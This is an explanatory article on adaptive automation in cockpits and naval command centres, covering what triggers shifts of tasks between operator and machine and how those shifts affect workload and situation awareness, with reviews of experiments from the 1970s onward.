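# Adaptive automation: what triggers a shift of tasks, and what the shift does to operator awareness

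## What adaptive automation is and the problem it was meant to solve

In adaptive automation, the system itself can start a change in who does a task, or in how much of it the machine does, while work is under way. Engineers and psychologists who studied aircraft cockpits developed the idea from the mid-1970s onward. They hoped it would remedy a weakness of ordinary automation, which is that people who only watch a machine tend to lose track of what it is doing.

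A pilot in a flight simulator uses a joystick to hold the aircraft on course (the tracking task) while watching the engine gauges and balancing fuel between tanks. Several gauges then show faults in quick succession, and one tank runs low. A computer has been estimating her workload throughout, and when the estimate passes a set limit, it takes over the steering. She clears the faults and sorts out the fuel, and once the estimate has dropped, the computer returns the steering to her. Each change of control is called a shift, and the change back to the pilot is a return to manual control. The condition that makes the system act is the trigger. In this example it is a workload estimate, but designers have also used mission events, performance scores and physiological signals.

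Control also shifts between pilot and machine with an ordinary autopilot, but the pilot makes the switch. The psychologist Mark Scerbo drew the distinction the field still uses between adaptable automation, where only the operator can start a shift, and adaptive automation, where the system can. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, describes a shift that isn't adaptive. A crew has set up an automatic landing when strong winds force a switch to a runway without the equipment for it, so the pilots disengage the autopilot and fly the approach by hand. The task has moved from the autopilot to the pilots in mid-flight, but no criterion built into the system triggered the change. A system that proposes a shift and waits for the pilot to agree is a less clear case. It counts as adaptive under the definition in Morrison (1993), *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC)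 Program*, a US Navy research report, because that definition covers automation that turns itself on or off with or without the operator's explicit consent.

### Who does what, and when

The word "automation" is used in many ways. As a rule of thumb, *Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) defines it as a device that does, partly or fully, something the pilot used to do, partly or fully. Deciding which jobs go to people and which to machines is called function allocation. For decades designers relied on a list, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts in 1951, of what people do better (improvising, exercising judgment, noticing faint signals) and what machines do better (fast, precise, repetitive work). Others automated whatever they could and left the rest to the operator, or allocated tasks by cost.

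All of these methods fix the allocation once. Inagaki objects that a person who is better at a task may not always be better at it, because people tire and struggle under time pressure. He points to lateral and vertical navigation, two functions that airline pilots and automation already pass back and forth. Pilots usually handle both during takeoff, may give vertical navigation to the automation in the climb, often give up both in cruise, and may take one back for the descent. None of the four ways to assign these two functions permanently is practical.

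A task can also be partly automated. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank's 1978 scale, which Inagaki reproduces in simplified form, has ten levels. At level 1 the person does everything unaided. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves; at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person vetoes it in time; at level 7 it acts and then informs the person. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person. A shift can therefore move a task a few levels along the scale. It can also move only part of a task, or change what the task demands, as when a pilot switches from hand controls to spoken commands.

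### People who only watch

The case against fixed automation concerns its effect on the person supervising it. Parasuraman and colleagues quote McDaniel's 1988 argument about fighter aircraft. A pilot who constantly watches an automated critical function can step in about one second after it fails, but a pilot who is busy elsewhere needs several seconds to notice the failure, work out what has failed and refresh his picture of the situation. In many situations the aircraft would not survive that delay, so the pilot has to keep watching and the automation frees none of his attention.

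People who watch automation instead of doing the task lose awareness of its state and readiness to take over, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem. One cause is automation-induced complacency, in which operators who are busy with other tasks and expect the automation to work stop checking it properly. Another cause, unrelated to trust, is the generation effect: people remember actions they chose themselves better than actions chosen for them. The psychologist Christopher Wickens points to this effect in Hancock, Jagacinski and colleagues' *Human-Automation Interaction Research* (2013). An operator might check the automation faithfully and still poorly understand why the system is in its present state.

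How good was the evidence for all this when researchers began to propose a cure? Rather thin, on Parasuraman and colleagues' own reckoning. They cite accidents in which poor monitoring played a major part, but few laboratory studies, and those disagreed:

- Wickens and Kessel (1981) had people detect sudden changes in the behaviour of a system they were either steering or merely watching. The watchers were slower.
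- Idaszak (1989) found the same advantage for active operators in a simulated process-control task. Her passive group, however, had to watch a video of nature scenes and answer questions about it, so distraction may explain the gap.
- Fuld, Liu and Wickens (1987) used a task in which customers had to go to the right queue, and people caught more wrong assignments when they only watched. But the watchers were seeing a replay of their own earlier decisions, which may have helped them.
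- Kibbe and Wilson (1989) ran three experiments with a simulated electronic-warfare display and found no significant effect of automation on how much people remembered from it.

Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that the deficit might be confined to continuous tracking tasks. Adaptive automation had been proposed before anyone had measured well the deficit it was meant to correct.

Shifting tasks may make things worse as well as better, because it can lead to mode errors. A mode error is an action that would be right in one mode of a system but is taken while the system is in another. With an ordinary autopilot, our pilot would press a button to take back the steering. Suppose instead that the computer returns it to her and she does not notice. She leaves the joystick alone, which was correct a moment ago, and the aircraft drifts. Her error comes from mode confusion, a mistaken belief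 about which mode the system is in or why.

Mental workload is how much of a person's limited capacity to attend, decide and respond their current tasks use. When it is too high, people drop tasks or make mistakes, but too low a workload also does harm. In a 1970s flight simulation experiment by Walden and Rouse, participants raised more false alarms about faulty subsystems when flying was easier and faults were rarer. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore wanted designers to optimise the pilot's workload rather than minimise it.

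### Measuring what the operator knows

"Losing track" is too vague to test, so most researchers adopted the definition of situation awareness that the engineer Mica Endsley set out in *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (1995). It has three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting what they will do next. Attention and working memory limit how much of this a person can manage. In the fuel task, level 1 is seeing that a tank's reading is falling, level 2 is understanding that it is falling because a pump has stopped, and level 3 is foreseeing that the tank will drop below its safe level unless another pump goes on soon. A pilot can read every gauge correctly without understanding what the readings mean or foreseeing what will happen next.

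Endsley's test, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), measures this directly. The experimenter freezes the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict and blanks the displays. The operator then answers questions such as which tank is lowest, whether a pump has failed, and what will happen next if nobody acts. The experimenter scores the answers against what the simulator recorded at that moment. The score therefore does not depend on how aware operators feel, and asking during the task captures knowledge that would have faded by the end. Kibbe and Wilson had asked their questions only after each scenario ended.

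SAGAT requires a simulator that can be paused, and each freeze interrupts the work under study. It also scores people on what they remember, but a skilled pilot may not memorise a reading that is available at a glance. A low score therefore does not quite prove that the operator would have acted badly.

### Where the idea came from

Raja Parasuraman, in his part of Hancock and colleagues, traces adaptive automation back to the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider in 1960. The concept took shape in 1974, in an Air Force-sponsored project at the University of Illinois on artificial intelligence in the cockpit. In an account quoted by Inagaki, William Rouse, an engineer on the project, says the team at first focused on getting the technology to work and gave hardly any thought to how pilots would deal with it. Then they ran into situations in which pilot and computer chose reasonable but conflicting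 courses of action. Fitts's list did not help them resolve these conflicts, so Rouse asked why a task that either could do acceptably should be permanently assigned to one of them.

In a 1976 progress report to NASA covering May to October, *Pilot Interaction with Automated Airborne Decision Making Systems*, Rouse, Chu and colleagues wrote that the allocation of decisions "should be dynamic" and should avoid conflict between pilot and computer. They treated the cockpit as a queue with two servers, in which the pilot and the computer attend to events that arrive at random. The design question is when the computer should start handling events.

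In the late 1970s, Chu and Rouse reported an experiment in *Pilot Decision Making in a Computer-Aided Flight Management Situation*. Eight engineering students flew a simulated aircraft while six dials showed the state of its subsystems. When a pointer dropped, the student had to handle the event by working through a checklist. If the number of waiting events reached a threshold, the computer began handling them too, and it switched off once none remained. The threshold stayed at three under a fixed policy, but under an adaptive policy it fell to one whenever an autopilot malfunction forced the student to fly by hand. Before the computer took an event, a symbol flashed over the dial for up to four seconds so that the student could claim the event first, and a line on the screen showed which subsystem the computer was working on. Chu and Rouse wanted that display because two decision makers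 who cannot see what the other is doing may compete for the same task, which causes confusion and adds workload.

The aid shortened how long events waited and improved the students' ratings, and the adaptive policy cut the delay further. This is evidence that adaptive aiding can relieve overload. It has little bearing on awareness, because Chu and Rouse measured delays, errors and effort, and they had the computer handle the subsystems with perfect accuracy, so there were no mistakes for anyone to catch.

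Rouse recalled in 1988 that when his group first described the concept to pilots in 1974 and 1975, the pilots' comments "ranged from thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule". By 1987 he found them positive but still conservative. By then the US Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency were backing Pilot's Associate, a set of cooperating knowledge-based programs meant to track the state of the aircraft and its surroundings, respond to threats and give the pilot information when it was needed. The project exposed many gaps in the technology.

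Systematic experiments on adaptive automation began with the Navy's Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits program, which paid for research at the Naval Air Warfare Center in Pennsylvania, the Catholic University of America and the University of Minnesota. Parasuraman later wrote that the program started in 1980, but that must be a mistake, because Morrison describes studies from its third and fourth years in a report of May 1993, which puts the start at about 1989. Experiments were clearly needed, since Parasuraman and colleagues, who laid out the theory for the program, admitted that their design advice rested mostly on "armchair" analysis and that nobody had yet reliably demonstrated the benefits of adaptive automation in a laboratory, simulator or cockpit.

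The program's researchers relied heavily on versions of one laboratory task, the Multi-Attribute Task Battery. NASA had developed it, and most later experiments on adaptive automation also use it. One person does three jobs at once on a computer screen. The tracking job is to keep a wandering target in the centre with a joystick. The monitoring job is to watch lights and gauges and press a button when one goes out of bounds. The fuel job is to turn pumps on and off to keep the tanks at the right level. Morrison and his co-workers sorted these jobs by the kind of decision they require. Monitoring and tracking call for much the same response each time, while the fuel job needs strategy, because the same reading can require different actions at different moments.

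The battery suits the question well because an experimenter can automate any one of the three jobs, leave the other two with the participant, and see how all three are affected. In a typical Navy schedule, participants did all the jobs manually, then had one automated for a period, then returned to fully manual work. The experimenter can also deliberately make the automation fail and count how many failures the participant catches. The battery lacks a cockpit's complexity and any real danger, and the participants are often students with no flying experience.

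### Relief, re-engagement and the risk of confusion

Adaptive automation can shift tasks in either direction, for different reasons. Giving work to the machine is meant to relieve overload, so it should immediately lower workload and improve performance on the tasks the person keeps. Returning work to the person is meant to counter disengagement. Any benefit should appear later, when the task is automated again and something goes wrong with it. Parasuraman and colleagues mention that many pilots of highly automated aircraft already took the controls from time to time on their own initiative because they feared losing their basic skills.

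The same error can be a reason to give an operator less work or more. A pilot who misses a fault on a gauge may be overloaded, in which case the system should take over a task, or she may have stopped paying attention, in which case it should give her one. A system that treats every missed fault as a sign of overload will take work from a bored pilot and leave her with even less to do. Parasuraman and colleagues recognized part of this difficulty when they asked for diagnostic measures of workload, which show which component of a person's mental capacity is under- or over-stressed, and noted that progress on such measures had been slow.

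Adaptive automation was meant to keep people engaged by shifting tasks between person and machine at the right times. The machine would take over when workload peaked, and the person would do the task often enough to know its state and stay in practice. If this works, people who occasionally take a task back from the automation should afterwards catch more automation failures and answer SAGAT questions better than people whose automation never changes.

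The same 1992 report also contains a rival prediction. To juggle several tasks, a person needs a practised routine for switching between them, and Parasuraman and colleagues suggested that this routine may take time to retrieve after a long spell of automation. If the system moves the pilot rapidly in and out of manual control, however, the routine may never form properly. The cycle time, which is how long a task stays automated before it shifts back, could therefore be too long or too short. Together with the worry that two decision makers may compete for one task, this leads to the prediction that shifts leave people unsure who is in control. If so, slow responses and mode errors should cluster just after each shift and increase as shifts become more frequent.

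Both predictions could hold for the same operator. She might fumble for a few seconds after the steering returns to her, then watch it more closely for the next 15 minutes. An experiment that reports only her average over the whole session could miss either effect.

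## Shifts triggered by events and by models of the operator

Whether a shift helps an operator or confuses her depends partly on what sets it off. In their 1992 report, Parasuraman and colleagues sorted the possible triggers into four groups:

- Critical-event logic shifts a task when something listed in advance happens, such as a missile appearing on the radar.
- Workload assessment uses the operator's performance, or her own ratings, to estimate how hard she is working.
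- Psychophysiological assessment uses bodily signals such as heart rate, pupil size or the electrical activity of the brain.
- Performance modelling uses a theory of how operators work to calculate when one of them is likely to need help.

A hybrid system combines two or more of these triggers. Triggers based on critical events or operator models do not require measuring the operator in real time, so she wears no sensors and designers can do much of the work in advance. But the system then acts on what is usually true of someone in her situation, which may not be true of her.

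### Rules that respond to events

Barnes and Grossman described three versions of critical-event logic in a 1985 report for the US Naval Weapons Center. Under emergency logic, the system carries out the whole response without the pilot, for example when a surface-to-air missile comes within a critical distance. Under executive logic, the system carries out every step before the decision but leaves the decision to the pilot. Under automated display logic, the system prepares for an event by taking over the less important display work so that the pilot can concentrate on what matters most.

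AEGIS, the US Navy's ship-defence system, shifts tasks according to its "doctrine", a small set of if-then rules that the ship's commander sets to suit the situation. Parasuraman and colleagues describe three operating modes. In manual mode, the operator controls everything. In automatic-special mode, an event such as an enemy aircraft coming within a set range makes the system prepare a missile, and the operator presses the fire button. In fully automated mode, used when an attack leaves too little time for a person to react, the system defends the ship without the operator. The commander's choice of mode is an adaptable shift, while the system's unprompted preparation of a missile is an adaptive one.

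Such a rule uses facts about the outside world, such as range, and nothing about the operator. An officer with an empty screen gets the same help at the same range as one trying to identify ten aircraft at once. Even automated display logic, which exists to relieve the pilot, assumes that the event will always push her workload past her limit. A very good pilot may still have plenty of capacity and lose work she could have done well. It is probably more dangerous when a pilot is struggling with several minor faults and gets no help because none of them is on the list of critical events.

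One advantage of event-based rules is that people can write them before combat, when they have time to think, and can follow current tactics. The designers of AEGIS kept its rule base small and "non-expert" so that the planner could understand what the rules would do. Parasuraman and colleagues thought that even such simple rules might interact in unforeseen ways in a complex environment. Events can also shift tasks from the automation to the person, as when the autopilot of Air France flight 447 disconnected and the pilots had to fly manually.

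*Adaptive Automation and Cue Invocation*, a 2013 US Naval Research Laboratory paper by Gartenberg, Breslow and colleagues, compared an event rule, which takes no account of the operator, with a hybrid rule that does. Forty-five students each supervised five simulated drones and had to steer them around hazards. For one group, the event rule made a hazard flash as soon as a drone's path crossed it. For the other, the hybrid rule made it flash only when a model using eye-tracking data gave a high probability that the student would not deal with it in time. Warnings came about 41 seconds before a possible collision under the event rule and about 27 seconds before under the hybrid.

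The drones suffered 2.7 instances of damage on average with the event rule and 3.8 with the hybrid, a difference that could easily be chance. The students' mistakes differed, however. Those who got the early warning more often looked at the hazard, turned to something else and failed to come back in time. Those who got the late warning tended to miss the hazard entirely more often, though this difference fell just short of statistical significance. The system only drew attention to a hazard and left the steering to the student, so the experiment tested the timing of help rather than changes of control. It also had no group without warnings, so it cannot show how much either trigger helped.

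### Predicting when an operator will fall behind

A designer can calculate the operator's workload instead of measuring it. *A queueing model of pilot decision making in a multi-task flight management* (Walden and Rouse, 1977) treats the pilot as the only server in a queue and faults in the aircraft's subsystems as the customers. Steering is a customer with priority, so whenever the aircraft strays noticeably off course, the pilot interrupts her current task to correct it.

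Suppose that each of six subsystems develops a fault about once a minute, so that a fault arrives every 10 seconds on average, and that the pilot takes 6 seconds on average to clear one. She is busy 60% of the time. If faults arrive at random and clearing times vary randomly, the simplest queueing formula gives the average delay between a fault and its repair as the average clearing time divided by the share of her time that is free, which is 6 ÷ 0.4, or 15 seconds. If the autopilot then fails and interruptions from steering stretch the average clearing time to 8 seconds, she is busy 80% of the time and the delay rises to 8 ÷ 0.2, or 40 seconds. Increasing the clearing time by a third has nearly tripled the delay. A system that runs this calculation can start helping as soon as the autopilot fails, before a backlog builds up.

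The formula overestimates the delay because it allows any number of faults to accumulate, while six subsystems can produce at most six at once. Chu and Rouse therefore simulated the queue. In its general form, their threshold rule weights each waiting fault by the penalty for leaving it. The computer starts helping when the total reaches an upper threshold and stops when it falls to a lower one. Rouse and colleagues had found this kind of rule in queueing theory, where it is the cheapest policy for a server that costs money to run and to switch on and off.

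Chu and Rouse noticed that if running and switching the computer carries almost no penalty, the policy with the lowest penalty is to leave it on all the time. Shortening delays is then not a reason to return work to the pilot. They needed other reasons, and argued for returning work because the pilot will often do the task better than the computer and because people perform best when their workload stays within an acceptable range.

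They then looked for the upper threshold that suited each situation with the pilot busy 70% of the time. These were the results when all faults counted equally:

| | Each subsystem fails about once a minute | Each subsystem fails about every 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| No steering to do | 7 | 3 |
| Pilot steers by hand | 3 | 1 |

A threshold of seven waiting faults apparently means that the computer never starts, since there are only six subsystems and each dial can show only one fault at a time. The pilot needs no help when she has little to do. When she is steering and faults are frequent, a single waiting fault is enough to start the computer.

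Chu and Rouse compared the model with the eight students in their experiment. With the autopilot on, faults rare and no computer aid, the model's average delay was 9.73 seconds and the students' was 9.71. The match was looser when the students steered by hand without aid. The model gave 20.1 seconds against a measured 23.6 when faults were rare, and 32.9 against 27.8 when they were frequent. Chu and Rouse did not adjust any numbers to improve the fit, but they had estimated the steering figures from the same students' stick movements, so this was not an independent prediction. With rare faults and hand steering, the students' delays also varied much more than the model allowed, with a standard deviation of about 23.5 seconds instead of about 16. Because delays vary this much, a threshold that is right on average will often bring help too early or too late for a particular pilot at a particular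 moment.

The model also assumes that the pilot scans the dials in order of importance at a steady rate and never mistakes a healthy dial for a faulty one. According to Parasuraman and colleagues, participants in Walden and Rouse's experiment "smoothed" the route on the map and flew a simpler version of it, which may be why a harder route did not slow their handling of faults any more than an easy one did. More seriously, the model leaves out boredom. In a queue, fewer tasks can only mean shorter delays, so a system that relies on the model would not detect a problem with an underloaded pilot, even one raising the false alarms that Walden and Rouse recorded.

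### Guessing intentions and adding up demands

An intent-inference system compares the operator's actions with stored scripts, which are typical sequences of actions for reaching a goal. If a pilot slows down, descends and lowers the flaps, the system can match this to the script for landing, identify the next steps and offer help with any that she seems likely to miss or not have time for. Pilot's Associate, a US military programme of the 1980s, used a model of the pilot to decide when to adapt.

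Some early versions of these models assumed that people had no goals except those set by the task. The engineer Norman Geddes objected in 1985 that pilots have plans of their own, and his model included them. Parasuraman and colleagues doubted that scripts could cover everything a fighter pilot might intend. They also pointed out that an enemy will deliberately act unpredictably, so a good pilot will often have to improvise. When she does, the system may find no matching script, or it may match her actions to the wrong one and help her towards a goal she doesn't have. Slowing down and descending, for example, might be the start of a landing or a way to avoid another aircraft. If the system guessed wrong, she would have to stop its help just when she is busiest.

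A different approach is to add up what the tasks demand. Wickens's multiple-resource theory holds that people draw on several separate mental capacities, such as those for seeing and hearing, or for spatial and verbal information. Two tasks interfere when they draw on the same capacity and together demand more than is available. A pilot who is steering can listen to a radio message fairly easily but will struggle to study a map, because steering and map reading both need her eyes and her sense of space. A system built on this theory would automate one of two tasks when their combined demand on some capacity exceeds the limit.

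Practice can make the calculation wrong. The psychologist Tim Shallice proposed that people can learn to run two demanding tasks under a single higher-level routine. Parasuraman and colleagues took this to mean that performance need not suffer when two tasks compete for the same capacity. If so, a system using figures that suit a novice would take work from an experienced pilot who was coping. After a long spell of automation, the system can make the opposite error and leave work with a pilot who is struggling, because the total demand is the same as before but the pilot is out of practice at combining the tasks.

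### Estimating load from a warship's radar picture

de Greef and Arciszewski, in *Triggering Adaptive Automation in Naval Command and Control*, a 2009 chapter on Dutch naval research, combined event rules with a model of load. Officers in a ship's command centre work on tracks, which are the system's records of the aircraft and vessels around the ship. For each track they have to decide what kind of craft it is, whether it is friendly, neutral or hostile, whether it is a threat, and whether to use force against it. The computer makes its own assessment of every track in parallel, even when an officer is dealing with it. It can therefore take over some tracks and leave the rest to the officer.

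In local aiding, an event involving a single track triggers the shift. If an officer still hasn't identified an aircraft when it comes within a set distance of the ship, the system deals with that aircraft. Global aiding relieves an officer who has too much to do overall, and it should stop when the workload drops. The system therefore needs an estimate of workload. De Greef and Arciszewski took theirs from a model by Mark Neerincx with three factors: how much of the time the officer is occupied, how often she must switch between tasks, and how hard she has to think.

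The computer estimates each factor from something it can count. It uses the total number of tracks to estimate time occupied, and the number of different objects and tasks to estimate switching. It estimates difficulty from the number of unknown, suspect or hostile tracks, because an officer has to keep coming back to these, whereas a friendly aircraft needs little thought. The full design is a hybrid that also uses the officer's reaction times and the number of disagreements between the officer's assessments and the computer's.

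In the first of two experiments, 18 students identified tracks around a simulated ship and rated their workload every 100 seconds. There were 9, 19 or 34 tracks, of which 1, 7 or 16 respectively behaved in a hostile way. The ratings rose clearly at each step. This is mild support, because the differences between the steps were large. Both counts also rose together, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed.

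In the second experiment, four warfare officers and four assistants from the Royal Netherlands Navy worked through scenarios of about 20 minutes, some of conventional warfare and some of smuggling with a possible terrorist attack. In the smuggling scenarios, which had a higher proportion of ambiguous tracks, the officers left more tracks waiting for a first identification and responded more slowly to the computer's alerts, and more alerts piled up. Yet they did not rate their workload higher.

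De Greef and Arciszewski's explanation is that the officers protected themselves by paying attention to a smaller area around the ship and accepting the risk of leaving distant tracks unidentified. One officer said that his rating should have been at the maximum for much of the time, because he was not getting all the work done. The track count was a better guide than the officers' own ratings to how much work was left undone, but a poorer guide to how busy they felt. In the harder scenarios, warfare officers left more alerts unanswered than their assistants did, probably because they had been trained to concentrate on the difficult cases. Two people facing the same tracks can therefore need different help.

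The evidence that the model can trigger shifts well is weaker than de Greef and Arciszewski suggest. They tested hypotheses they had formed after a first look at the same data. More ambiguous tracks could also produce more disagreements between officer and computer even if the officer works equally well. This analysis covered only the runs without adaptive automation. The adaptive runs showed clearly better performance than the non-adaptive ones, but the system's triggers relied mainly on measured performance and less on the model of load.

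### Can operators see these shifts coming?

One argument for event rules and fixed schedules is that they surprise people less. An officer who knows the range at which AEGIS will prepare a missile can watch an aircraft approach that range. Operators can use a clock to anticipate a return to manual control every ten minutes, but they can't see a computer's estimate of their workload. Parasuraman and colleagues wanted explicit rules for how pilot and automation should interact, so that the pilot could "comprehend and anticipate" the shifts.

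But knowing the rule is useful only if the operator also knows that the event is about to happen. She does when the event is part of her own plan, such as the start of an attack run, but may not when a missile appears without warning, which is what emergency logic is for. The problem is harder with the naval safety net, where local aiding starts because the officer has missed or put off a track, so the shift may well happen where she isn't looking.

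Shifts are harder to anticipate when the rule that triggers them changes. The students rated their effort no lower under Chu and Rouse's adaptive policy, which had a changing threshold, than under the fixed one. Chu and Rouse suggested that the change was in effect too rarely to register, and that the students were too busy restoring the autopilot to notice the extra help. If a symbol on the screen and a threshold with only two settings did not make the change noticeable, changes made by a more elaborate model will probably be even harder to notice. Designers are still working on how to make adaptive systems easier to follow. Veyrié, Kebir and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting operational requirements for transparent adaptive automation strategies in air traffic control*, set out to establish what controllers need from such systems.

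Scheduled shifts should be the easiest to predict, because they depend on neither an outside event nor a hidden calculation. But an operator absorbed in a problem can lose track of the time, and a schedule may return a task to her during an emergency. Researchers could easily test whether operators anticipate shifts by adding a SAGAT question about who will control each task a minute later. Neither Chu and Rouse nor de Greef and Arciszewski report asking participants such a question, so the claim that event-driven shifts are easier to anticipate is based on reasoning about the rules rather than on what operators predicted.

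## Shifts triggered by measured performance and workload

Event rules and models act on what usually happens to an operator. A measured trigger acts on how this particular operator is doing now, so it can help an expert who is having a bad day and leave a coping novice alone. The system works in a loop:

1. It scores some part of her performance over a short period, such as the share of warning lights she answers in a minute.
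2. It compares the score with a criterion.
3. If the score has crossed the criterion, it shifts a task.
4. It scores her again, now that she has one task more or one fewer.

The fourth step makes the loop harder to design than it looks, because each shift changes the score that will decide the next one.

### Finding the capacity that a good score hides

An obvious trigger is poor performance on the primary task, the one the system might take over. For example, the system could automate steering when a pilot steers badly. But this measure can miss a high workload, because people protect their most important task by working harder at it. Parasuraman and colleagues noted that pilots may perform very well only by accepting a high workload and neglecting less critical tasks, and that adding a minor task may then make their performance worse.

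Two pilots may get the same steering score even though one steers with ease and the other needs all her effort. If both must also press a key whenever a small light comes on, the first may answer nearly every light while the second misses half of them. The score on this secondary task indicates how much capacity the primary task leaves over. Parasuraman and colleagues considered variations on this method the most reliable of the sensitive workload measures. The method relies on pilots treating the lights as less important than steering. A pilot who answers every light but steers worse as a result will seem to have spare capacity.

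A workload measure must also be sensitive and diagnostic. A sensitive measure changes when workload changes, and to serve as a trigger, it must do so within seconds or minutes. A diagnostic measure shows which of the operator's capacities is overloaded. Without a diagnostic measure, the system may take over radio calls for a pilot who has too much to look at, which does not reduce her visual workload.

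Different measures can also contradict each other. In Dutch simulations that Jorna described in Scerbo and Mouloua's *Automation Technology and Human Performance* (1999), air traffic controllers worked with and without software that detected and resolved conflicts between aircraft. Occasionally an aircraft failed to acknowledge a message, and the controller had to notice. With the software, controllers got better at noticing, and their heart rhythm and pupil size indicated a lower workload, yet they rated their workload as higher. A trigger based on the ratings would have given controllers more help when they had the software, even though the other measures indicated less need for it in that condition.

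In 1999 David Kaber and Jennifer Riley used a secondary task to trigger shifts in a simulated radar task. The secondary task was to watch a gauge and press a key to correct the pointer when it left its green zone. They based the shifts on the coefficient of variation of the gauge scores (the standard deviation divided by the mean) and found that the scores were sensitive to the workload changes that automation produced.

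Kaber, Prinzel and colleagues (2002), in *Workload-Matched Adaptive Automation Support of Air Traffic Controller Information Processing Stages*, developed this into a larger experiment. Forty students in five groups of eight had to find aircraft on a mostly hidden radar screen by moving a small viewing window, then clear each one to land in two steps. The researchers made it nearly impossible to clear them all. One group always worked by hand. The other four each got a different kind of automated help, which came and went:

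- moving the viewing window around the screen
- a table listing every aircraft's speed, distance and risk of collision
- a list of aircraft in order of priority
- carrying out the second clearing step automatically

The computer scored the gauge task every minute. The automation came on when a student's score fell more than one standard deviation below her practice average, and she went back to working by hand when it rose more than one standard deviation above that average. She got no warning of either shift. An experimenter heard a beep through an earpiece and switched the mode from another computer.

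The students spent 26% of their time with the help on, but the standard deviation was 20 percentage points, and one student never triggered it in either of two 20-minute trials. Students in the table group monitored the gauge worse with the table on than when they worked by hand. Kaber and colleagues suggested that the table held their attention while they tried to work out the best order for clearing the aircraft. The trigger depended on help freeing capacity, so it worked badly in this group. Students seldom scored low enough by hand to get the table, and once they had it, they were even less likely to score high enough to lose it. This group had significantly fewer shifts than the group whose second clearing step was automatic. A designer who looked only at the number of shifts might have concluded that the loop was stable and working well.

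With this exception, the loop responded to the students roughly as intended, but it is less clear that it helped them much. Ratings of overall workload did not differ significantly between the four groups with help and the group without it. In the second trial, students with the automatic second step cleared more aircraft during their manual minutes than students who always worked by hand. But no group had the same help all the time, and there was no yoked control, meaning participants who get another person's schedule of shifts regardless of their own scores. The experiment therefore cannot separate the benefit of help at measured moments from the benefit of help at any moment. Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, used a gauge trigger again with 40 people and also found that the kind of help mattered. During automated periods, they did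 better on the main task when the automation gathered information than when it supported decisions.

### Fixed limits, moving limits and workload profiles

The simplest criterion is a fixed limit, for example helping anyone who answers fewer than 70% of the lights. A single limit for everyone suits an average operator but is wrong for the rest, so Kaber and colleagues set each student's limit from that student's practice. Even a personal limit can go out of date. The students watched the gauge less well in the second trial than in the first, so the automation was on for longer. They may have been tired, but Kaber and colleagues also suggested that they had moved their attention to the radar task, where their performance improved. If so, the system gave extra help to people who had only changed their priorities.

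A limit can instead be set relative to the operator's average score over, say, the last ten minutes. This allows for practice and for differences between people, but it can miss a slow decline. If a pilot's score drops by a point every few minutes, her average falls too, and her score never gets far enough below it to trigger a shift.

Peter Hancock and Mark Chignell proposed in 1988 that the criterion should change whenever the operator's performance or the difficulty of the task changes. In their model, workload depends on how far the operator feels she is from her goal, how much time she has, and how much effort she needs to reach it in that time. They also allowed for people managing their own workload by planning ahead, rescheduling tasks or putting off part of one. A score can stay level because the operator has postponed work the system doesn't score, much as the Dutch naval officers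 left distant aircraft unidentified.

The third kind of criterion is a workload profile, a forecast of when the work will be hard. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Hilburn report a test of one in a chapter of Scerbo and Mouloua's volume. Twenty-four pilots did a 60-minute version of the Multi-Attribute Task Battery in which steering was hard for 20 minutes, easy for 20 and hard again for 20, like a takeoff, cruise and landing. For eight pilots, the shifts matched the profile: the computer held the altitude in the two hard phases, so they steered on only one axis, and gave them the engine-monitoring task for ten minutes in the easy phase. Another eight got the opposite arrangement, with work returned in the hard phases and help in the easy one, which the researchers called "clumsy" automation. The last eight had no shifts.

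The pilots with matched shifts did better on all three tasks than both other groups and rated their workload lower. Those with clumsy shifts did no better than those with no shifts. This is good evidence that badly timed shifts can cancel the benefit of adaptive automation, but weaker evidence about timing alone, because the matched group had help with steering for 40 minutes and the clumsy group for only 20. The researchers had also fixed the schedule in advance, so nothing about the pilots triggered the shifts.

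Researchers often cite a 1997 experiment by Hilburn, Jorna, Byrne and Parasuraman in favour of workload-based adaptation. It tested the Descent Advisor, software that calculates flight paths, detects conflicts and suggests solutions. Experienced air traffic controllers handled simulated airport arrivals without the software, with it all the time, or with it only when traffic was heavy. The trigger was therefore the level of traffic, and the experimenters used physiological signals only to measure the result.

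According to Kaber and colleagues, workload increased least under the adaptive schedule. A smaller increase need not mean a lower peak, because controllers who work without the software in quiet periods may start from a higher level. The comparison with constant automation is also odd, because both groups of trials offered the same software in heavy traffic. Hilburn reported in *Dynamic decision aiding* that pupil size in heavy traffic was about the same with constant help as with none, possibly because of a ceiling effect, in which a measure is already so high that it can hardly rise further. If so, pupil size cannot show how much the software helped when traffic was heaviest.

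### Why a task flips back and forth

An operator whose score hovers around a single limit can trigger one shift after another. In this invented example, a pilot's score is the percentage of lights she answers each minute. When the computer steers, her score is 8 points higher than it would otherwise be. Under the first rule, the computer steers for the next minute if she scores below 70, and otherwise she steers. Under the second rule, the computer takes the steering when she scores below 65 and returns it when she scores 80 or more. The third rule uses the same limits but adds a minimum dwell time of four minutes, during which the system will not shift the task again.

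| Minute | One limit | Two limits | Two limits and dwell time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pilot, 72 | pilot, 72 | pilot, 72 |
| 2 | pilot, 68 | pilot, 68 | pilot, 68 |
| 3 | computer, 79 | pilot, 71 | pilot, 71 |
| 4 | pilot, 67 | pilot, 67 | pilot, 67 |
| 5 | computer, 71 | pilot, 63 | pilot, 63 |
| 6 | pilot, 66 | computer, 74 | computer, 74 |
| 7 | computer, 82 | computer, 82 | computer, 82 |
| 8 | pilot, 62 | pilot, 62 | computer, 70 |
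| 9 | computer, 79 | computer, 79 | computer, 79 |
| 10 | pilot, 76 | computer, 84 | computer, 84 |
| 11 | pilot, 73 | pilot, 73 | pilot, 73 |
| 12 | pilot, 75 | pilot, 75 | pilot, 75 |

With a single limit on the pilot's score, steering switches between her and the computer eight times, though her condition is steadier than this suggests. When the computer takes over, her score rises because she has less to do. The system treats the rise as recovery and returns the steering to her, and her score falls again.

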